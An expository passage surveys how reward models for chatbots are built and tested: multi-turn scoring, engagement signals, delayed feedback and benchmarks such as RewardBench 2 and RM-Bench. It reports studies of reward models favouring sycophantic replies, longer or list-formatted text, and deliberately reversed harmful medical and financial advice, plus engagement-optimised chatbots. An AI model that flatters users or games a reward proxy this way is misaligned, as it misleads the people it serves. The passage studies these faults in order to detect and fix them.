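Developers can reduce shared mistakes by choosing raters who know the subject, but expertise is not enough. Wen and colleagues recruited programmers with relevant experience and paid raters more for correct decisions, but the steered programs still misled them. The study did not compare more and less capable raters. For the questions about long texts, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so extra time may help as much as extra skill.

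Software can also help raters by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, criticising a reply or staging a debate between two language models. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here. The help also has to give raters evidence they lack. Search engines and other tools improved the labels for Skywork-Reward-V2, but a persuasive critique from a language model could mislead a rater just as a persuasive reply can.

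Sharma and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no new judgements. Before the reward model scored a conversation, they added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n sampling then chose less sycophantic replies, so the reward model had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its usual scores did not fully reflect. But with or without this exchange, it did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 draws from a generator told to be sycophantic, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

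### Scores that keep the spread of opinion

Better evidence will not settle whether answers should be short or long, because neither group is wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore replaced the single score with a distribution. In one version, each reply has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the predicted share of raters who choose A over B is:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

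Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. The spread represents differences between raters or between their goals, not a shortage of data.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without telling the reward model which goal a rater had used. Hidden context accounted for an estimated 47% of the variation in value for the mixture, compared with 11% for helpfulness data alone and 23% for harmlessness data alone, which showed that the model had detected a conflict in the mixed data.

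A developer can use the spread to avoid replies that some raters would strongly reject. The developer scores each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which the reply should exceed 99% of the time, instead of by the average. A reply with an average of 2 and a spread of 0.5 scores about 0.8, while one with an average of 2.5 and a spread of 2 scores about −2.2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. A model that represented each distribution as a set of probabilities preferred it 32.1% of the time when scoring by the average and 13.4% with cautious scoring. Scored cautiously, it was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not use these scores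 to steer a model that generates replies.

Cautious scoring suits jailbreaks because a harmful reply should lose even if many raters find it helpful. It would be wrong for the college chatbot, where information about the Pell Grant matters greatly to some students and mildly annoys the rest. That information has a wide spread, so cautious scoring would lower its score further. A developer can use the spread to detect disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose preference should count.

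## Scoring one reply and scoring a whole conversation

Most reward models judge the next reply, given the conversation so far. Users care more about how the conversation turns out, and a reply that looks worse by itself can lead to a better result.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short speech for their sister's wedding. The chatbot can write one at once or ask a question first.

| | Writes at once | Asks first |
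|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, chatbot | Gives a complete but generic speech | Asks about length and family stories |
| Turn 2, user | Wants to add how she taught them to swim | Gives the length and the swimming story |
| Turn 3, chatbot | Inserts the story into the generic speech | Builds the speech around the story |

At turn one, 80% of raters choose the complete speech because the question gives the user nothing to use yet. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices scores the speech ln 4 (about 1.39) points higher than the question. Under the exact solution with β = 0.5, steering then makes the odds of writing at once, rather than asking, 16 times higher. At turn three, 75% of people would prefer the speech that followed the question, but the chatbot now seldom asks the question first.

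Scoring the two finished speeches would not reliably correct this. The reward model learned from comparisons between replies to the same conversation, but each of these speeches ends a different conversation. Scores have no shared zero point across conversations, so training does not ensure that the better speech scores higher.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that chatbots tend to guess what an ambiguous request means because they are trained on comparisons of single replies. They instead labeled replies by what happened one exchange later. Several simulated users asked the same factual question but could want different answers, and each reply's rank depended on how many users got the one they wanted. If two out of three users who ask about football mean the American game, a direct answer about it can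 satisfy two, while a good clarifying question can satisfy all three. If all three mean the same game, the question and the answer tie. The researchers gave ties to the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

Three language models scored 4–5% higher on a combined measure of correct and complete answers when trained on these labels than when trained on labels for single replies. But in the test, GPT-4 played the users and was told which answer each one wanted, whereas real users may not know what they want until they see a draft.

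### Comparing whole conversations

Another approach is to compare two finished conversations. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* with a simulated teacher and student. The generator played the teacher, and the student preferred to learn in certain ways, such as through discussion or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference labels.

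For the baseline, Gemini compared two possible replies at a given turn and was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. For the new method, it compared complete lessons. The researchers used these lesson comparisons to fit an ordinary reward model to finished conversations. Separately, they trained a network to compare two conversations directly and had the generator compete against itself. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the resulting lessons to those from the baseline.

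| | Generator with 770 million parameters | Generator with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for whole conversations | 54.8% | 82% |
| Direct comparison of whole conversations | 72.3% | 93–95% |

The last entry is a range because the paper's two figures for that contest add up to slightly more than 100%.

In another baseline, the researchers continued the lesson from each of the two replies and labeled the replies by which ending was better. The resulting generator won only 48.5% of contests against the ordinary baseline, with a smaller language model as the judge, even though the method seems suited to the wedding-speech problem. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they depend on how the old generator would have continued. For example, a clarifying question becomes more useful once the generator learns to make better use of the answer.

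Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the lessons in the table, so the results measure how well the generators learned Gemini's preferences, not whether students would learn more. The choice of outcome also matters. In the researchers' second test, a simulated car dealer learned to get a high price. Asking too much at first may look like a bad reply but still be part of a successful strategy, and the customer might not call that a good conversation.

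Public preference data offer little help with whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that most pairs in widely used datasets either have only one turn or differ only in the last one. Their method creates pairs that differ over several turns:

1. It takes the opening of an existing conversation and makes two copies.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro continues both for up to five turns, playing the user and the assistant.
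3. In one copy, the assistant answers normally. In the other, at every turn, it writes a good answer to a slightly different question from the one the user asked.
4. The normal conversation becomes the preferred one in the pair.

The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 existing ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They used it for best-of-n sampling, choosing from up to eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those produced using a reward model trained without the new pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

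Some of this improvement may have come from the baseline overfitting, because it made more passes through its data. Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps on 64 pairs at a time, so the baseline went through its smaller dataset about 2.2 times and the new model about 1.5 times. Gemini also wrote the new conversations, played the user in the test and judged the results, which may have favored the new model. The new model still picks whichever reply makes the conversation look best so far, so it could reject a useful question for the same reason as before.

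In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people rate both single turns and whole conversations that mixed text and images. Models that learned preferences about single turns matched people's judgements better than models that learned preferences about whole conversations directly. Language models acting as judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Comparing whole conversations is closer to what users care about, but it is harder and gives only one label for many replies.

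### Simulating what the user does next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating the next few turns several times and averaging the results. They don't fit a reward model to human choices. Each simulated conversation gets this score:

$$\text{task success} + \text{interactivity} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\ 1)$$

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a known good one. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The last term penalises long conversations, and λ sets how heavily.

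In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested, and the other asks about the user's requirements. A language model that rated immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. Scoring based on simulated conversations ranked the question higher, especially when the simulations ran for two or three more turns, because the question led to a program that passed every test. The user's later corrections to the first program didn't fully repair it.

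The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these scores. In simulated conversations, it solved 16.5% of difficult math problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. Its interactivity scores rose much more, but interactivity was part of the reward. A study with 201 people writing documents is better evidence. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% gave their document a top rating, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model, and they spent 10.4% less time.

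Some users complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. In a separate question-answering test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. The model had trained only on programming conversations, where requests often leave out details, so it may have learned to ask more often without learning when to ask.

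### Spreading a final score over the turns

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped. Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem of working this out credit assignment. A simple method gives every reply the final score, but then a pointless reply in a successful conversation gets the same reward as the reply that made it succeed.

A value model like the one in PPO can divide the credit among the replies. Each reply gets the change in the model's prediction of the final result. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user will get a wedding speech they will use. The chatbot asks a question, the user answers, and the prediction rises to 75%, so the question earns 0.15. The chatbot then writes the speech and the user keeps it, which makes the final result 1, so the speech earns 0.25. The total is 0.40, the final result minus the starting prediction.

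The intermediate predictions cancel out in this sum, so they change when the credit arrives but not which conversation scores highest. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend this property because it lets developers give feedback at every turn without changing the goal. But someone still has to choose the final result, and a poor value model can assign credit to the wrong replies and slow training.

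In their experiments, Shani and colleagues used a value model that made one prediction per turn instead of one per token. Their generators therefore learned from comparisons of whole conversations, without a separate human or Gemini label for every reply.

### Scoring how a conversation sounds

A transcript omits tone, pauses and emotion, so a reward model that reads only text can give the same score to a warm reply and a flat one. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on recordings of conversations and their transcripts. Some of their 11,630 training pairs compared real speech with synthetic speech of the same words. Others compared synthetic speech from a formal script with synthetic speech from a more conversational version. The researchers always labeled the real or more conversational version as better, instead of using raters' judgments.

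The 7-billion-parameter version chose real speech over synthetic speech 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both almost always chose the conversational script. Averaging the hidden vectors over the whole input was essential. A version that used only the last token's vector, as reward models for text usually do, was right 50.1% of the time overall, about the same as guessing.

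The model was also 91–98% accurate on three other speech synthesisers, which suggests that it didn't merely learn to detect the flaws of one. A dedicated detector of fake speech was only 39% accurate on one of those three. In a small listening test with 20 randomly chosen pairs, however, people agreed with the built-in label 76.7% of the time, well below the model's accuracy. The model may be using differences that people don't hear or don't mind.

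Its scores also vary with the source of the recording. The better version of an unscripted YouTube conversation typically scored about 0.8, while the better version of a scripted studio recording had a median score of −0.24, even though the loss included a term that pulls scores towards an average of zero. Lu and colleagues interpret the shift as the model adjusting to how expressive each kind of conversation can be. The shift means that developers can't directly compare scores from different sources. Subtracting the average score for each prompt, as GRPO does, removes a shift that all the replies share, but it would not stop a generator from raising its score by imitating the sound of a YouTube recording.

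### When users keep talking

What users do in a real conversation can also indicate how well it is going. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained on such behavior for Chai, an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers labeled each reply by whether the user kept talking and, separately, by whether the user asked the chatbot to try again. The reward models predicted these labels, and the chatbot showed the highest-scoring of four candidate replies.

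The researchers assigned new users to a chatbot with one of three reward models or to the same chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another try | +3.6% | +24.7% |
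| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users of the three, though the figures for returning users are uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points. Developers who judged the models by conversation length alone would have chosen the worst one for bringing people back.

Conversation length also depends on things other than reply quality. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot hasn't answered the question. Wu and colleagues penalised long conversations for this reason, so extra messages could lower the score in their system but raise it in Chai's.

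Return visits are a better sign that people found the app worthwhile, at least for entertainment. But people may also return out of habit or dependence, and the researchers did not measure whether users were better off. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up data in GPT-4o is another reason not to treat users' immediate approval as a measure of what is good for them.

### After people have acted on the reply

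Some replies can be judged properly only after the conversation has ended. For example, travel advice may look excellent until the traveller finds the hotel closed. Anderson and colleagues argue that chatbot companies should offer at least one optional mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. They give the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a romantic interest. Comparing single replies would not penalise a chatbot for repeatedly answering "They're probably just busy", because that may be a reasonable reply each time, even though weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship.

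Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users days or weeks later about regret, clarity or progress towards a goal. They accept that the answers are noisy, that collecting them can invade privacy, and that a company would be deciding what is good for its users. They want users to choose the mode, see why the chatbot disagrees with them and be able to overrule it. Those safeguards help with paternalism more than with noise, since many things besides a chatbot's advice affect how someone feels a month later.

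*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rate the same conversation differently later. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks and rated their conversations with chatbots on a five-point scale. If they later opened an email on a similar topic, the extension showed them the old conversation and asked them to rate it again. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, made 44 hours apart on average.

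Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of them. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. But another participant rated a reply about a school project as more relevant and accurate after reading several research papers.

The evidence for a general decline in trust is weak. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly (p = 0.045), and that change would not be significant after a standard correction for five tests. People who start with high ratings also have more room to lower them than to raise them. Most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't prove that the person had acted on the advice. The study does show that some people change their minds within two days, which a rating given during the conversation cannot capture.

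Nobody in the study trained a reward model on the later ratings, and 71 pairs would be far too few to do so. Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them. This order makes sense because researchers could use a small number of delayed judgements to detect that a reward model favors advice people come to regret, even if there are too few to train a new one.

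## Testing a reward model before relying on it

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are preference pairs kept out of training. Razin and colleagues count a tied score as half right. The held-out pairs should come from new conversations and preferably new raters, because a reward model can memorise the habits of the people it learned from.

Even a perfect reward model would be expected to match raters' choices less than 100% of the time, because raters disagree. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a model that picks A matches a randomly chosen rater only 70% of the time. The highest expected score on a whole test is the average, across all pairs, of the percentage of people who prefer the more popular reply. If that percentage is 90% for half the pairs and 60% for the rest, the highest expected score is 75%.

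The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is above the rate at which raters agree with each other. If every pair split raters 75 to 25, two random raters would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues measured. But a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a random rater 75% of the time. An accuracy of 72% could therefore be excellent on a dataset like this and poor on one where raters agree much more often.

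*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and language-model judges on about 16,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. The best reward model matched 66.6% of users' votes, and the best group of judges matched 68.6%. Each pair had only one vote, so it's unclear from the data how much of the shortfall came from disagreement among voters.

### RewardBench 2

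A benchmark can avoid most of this disagreement by using replies that are clearly right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,865 prompts in six parts. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not been published before. The last column shows the scores of the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built from Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest average in the benchmark's ranking.

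| Part | Prompts | What makes a reply good | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models find it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines what a chatbot should not do | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the user's question and not a slightly different one | 98.4 |
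| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers | 81.2 |

In every part of the benchmark except ties, the reward model has to score one good reply above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. This is harder than judging pairs because the model fails if it overrates even one bad reply, as Zhou and Li's results on RMGAP showed.

The ties part also tests the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the user asks for a color of the rainbow, and the model scores "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and "brown" 4.0. Both right answers beat the wrong one, but the model loses credit because the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". Steering the chatbot with these scores would do more to make it always answer "red" than to stop it from answering "brown".

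The top model averaged 84.1 across the six parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored higher in math (89.8) but lower on average (79.5). The ranking predates the language models of 2026, so better judges probably exist now.

### RM-Bench and the effect of style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates content from style, which RewardBench 2 does not do. It presents every right and wrong reply in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In one example, the wrong reply says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. A reward model scored the right reply 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong reply scored 4.66.

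Comparing each version of the right reply with each version of the wrong reply gives nine comparisons per prompt. In easy comparisons the right reply has the more elaborate style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. The table includes newer figures that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
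| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (the 2024 leader) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR 10.7B, trained with DPO | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The 2024 leader did worse than guessing when style favored the wrong reply. The newest of the three models does much better, but it still scores about 22 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. SOLAR does almost as well on the hard comparisons, but its low score on the easy ones suggests it tends to score plain replies higher. A developer should therefore look at both scores together.

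### Why accuracy can mislead

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the chatbot it produces. One cause is that accuracy measures only whether the better response scores higher, not by how much, so a reward model can be accurate even if its scores are too close together to steer the generator efficiently. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed helpfulness and harmlessness models gave scores closer to zero than the single-goal models, even on pairs the mixed models ordered correctly.

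Accuracy is also barely affected by errors on rare replies, even when the reward model gives them very high scores. In the earlier three-reply example, the reward model badly overrates C, which the generator rarely writes before steering. If a test draws pairs of different replies from this generator, only about 4% of the pairs include C, so the reward model is about 96% accurate despite an error that makes strong steering harmful.

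Another common concern is that benchmarks use replies from systems other than the generator being steered. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, which is a good reason to include replies from many systems. But using only the steered generator's replies may not make a test better at predicting results after steering. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and found no consistent improvement.

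The quality of the replies in the test mattered more. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contained a middling reply and a poor one. For PPO, which changes the generator more, the most informative pairs contained one of the best replies and a middling one.

### Benchmark scores and results after steering

Wen, Lou and colleagues tested how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the improvement it produces in a generator. They trained ten reward models, each on data with a different proportion of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and used the other nine to steer generators. They then measured each generator's improvement as a share of the improvement from steering directly with the true standard. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different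 results.

Calibration was a much worse predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate on RewardBench 2. The experiment used random label errors, which are simpler than the shared biases of real raters, so accuracy may be a weaker predictor in practice.

Frick and colleagues had nine reward models choose better and worse replies to the same 8,000 prompts, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting chatbots. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted how its chatbot did in the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they looked mainly at each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a chatbot in training can exploit a weakness in any one of them.

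With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 means the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, which makes the best one look better than it is. Four of the nine chatbots were rated slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error. The lowest-rated chatbot was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters. Among these strong reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench went with worse chatbots.

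Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87. They also used 17 reward models with PPO to train a generator that had scored 54.1 on a set of tasks before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Generator's score after PPO |
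|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the generator | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family and prompts, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very poor reward models, but above a score of about 50, a higher score hardly helped. The three highest-scoring reward models barely improved the generator, even though they gave the best results of the 17 in best-of-n sampling. They were built from a different version of Llama 3.1 8B than the generator. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

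Later studies also found that general scores can be poor guides:

- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always give a better chatbot. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making replies longer, while replies stayed much steadier in length with a 72-billion-parameter one.
- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) steered generators with 17 reward models. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, and a benchmark about culture explained more than 60%.
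- *R-Align* (2026) studied judges that explain their verdicts. Their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with results after steering, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checked their reasons. The judges' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, which left little variation for accuracy to explain.

A specialised benchmark does not always predict results much better than a general one. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, had a correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results in counselling, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. That difference is too small to mean much, and the study judged responses by their similarity to a counsellor's reply.

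### Reversed advice and a five-point drop

A reward model can prefer harmful advice and still have a high average score. When Puri and Prakash trained a Llama-based reward model to prefer such advice, its RewardBench 2 score fell only from 83.8 to 79.0 for the financial version and 78.5 for the medical one. Both versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model (77.9) and would have placed in the top ten of Malik and colleagues' ranking.

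Scores fell most in precise instruction following, by 9.7 and 11.9 points, which would not lead a developer to suspect bad advice. The safety part mostly tests whether a reward model recognises requests that a chatbot should decline. It does not test whether sound medical advice scores higher than dangerous advice that sounds calm and plausible.

### Tests closer to the real use

Best-of-n is an easy way to try out a reward model because it requires no training. The developer draws, say, 32 replies to each prompt from the generator that the reward model will steer, then has people or a reliable checker judge the reply that the reward model scores highest. Random subsets of the same 32 replies give the results for smaller n. Frick and colleagues plotted such results against n for tasks with checkable answers. On one set of programming problems, the curves for many reward models fell as n grew,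 a sign of overoptimisation.

Good best-of-n results don't guarantee good results from reinforcement learning, as the PPO experiment showed, so the developer also needs a short training run. People should compare replies from several versions saved during the run with replies from the original generator, without knowing which is which. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, about 2,000 votes per chatbot were enough to measure its rating to within about ten Elo points, or 1.4 percentage points of win rate between evenly matched chatbots. Detecting a large decline takes far fewer votes.

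For topics outside the training data, a developer can follow Puri and Prakash in testing about 100 new pairs per topic, reporting margins as well as accuracy, and training a harmless control for comparison. A hundred pairs can reveal a reversal but can't rule out rare errors, because a model that makes no mistakes on them could still be wrong about 3% of the time.

To test a suspect feature, the developer compares scores for pairs of replies with and without it, as OpenAI did with creature words. People should judge the same pairs, because they may like the feature too. The developer should also count how often the feature appears in the generator's replies before and after the trial run.

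### An example audit

In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained a reward model on 20,000 preference pairs about cooking and wants to use it to steer a general household assistant.

1. **Find the ceiling.** Ten people judge 200 held-out cooking pairs, and the developer checks how often each person agrees with the majority of the other nine. The answer is 76%, and the reward model's accuracy is 73%. More cooking data would probably improve it only slightly.
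2. **Test other topics.** The developer collects 100 pairs on each of eight topics, including allergies, first aid and money. Each pair has a sound reply and a plausible harmful one, and someone who knows the subject checks it. The reward model is right on 96 of the allergy pairs but only 58 of the first-aid pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.
3. **Test a suspect feature.** Recipes usually contain lists, so the developer rewrites 100 replies about other topics with and without lists. The reward model prefers the list 90 times, and most people prefer it 55 times. The developer adds training pairs on those topics in which the better reply has no list.
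4. **Try best-of-n.** The generator writes 32 replies to each of 300 prompts, half of them about cooking. Raters compare the highest-scoring reply from 4, 16 and 32 draws with a random one. For cooking, the chosen replies keep winning more often as n grows. For other topics, they win less often with 32 draws than with 4.
5. **Run a short trial of reinforcement learning.** The developer saves five versions of the generator. Raters compare each with the original on 200 cooking prompts and 200 others, which measures each win rate to within about seven percentage points. The developer also reads 50 replies from each version together to look for repeated phrases.
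6. **Decide where to use the score.** The first-aid result is reason enough not to steer the whole assistant with this reward model. The developer can use it only for cooking and rely on a general reward model elsewhere, after testing that one too. Alternatively, the developer can collect first-aid comparisons, retrain the model and repeat the audit with new test pairs, because the old ones have already guided the repair.
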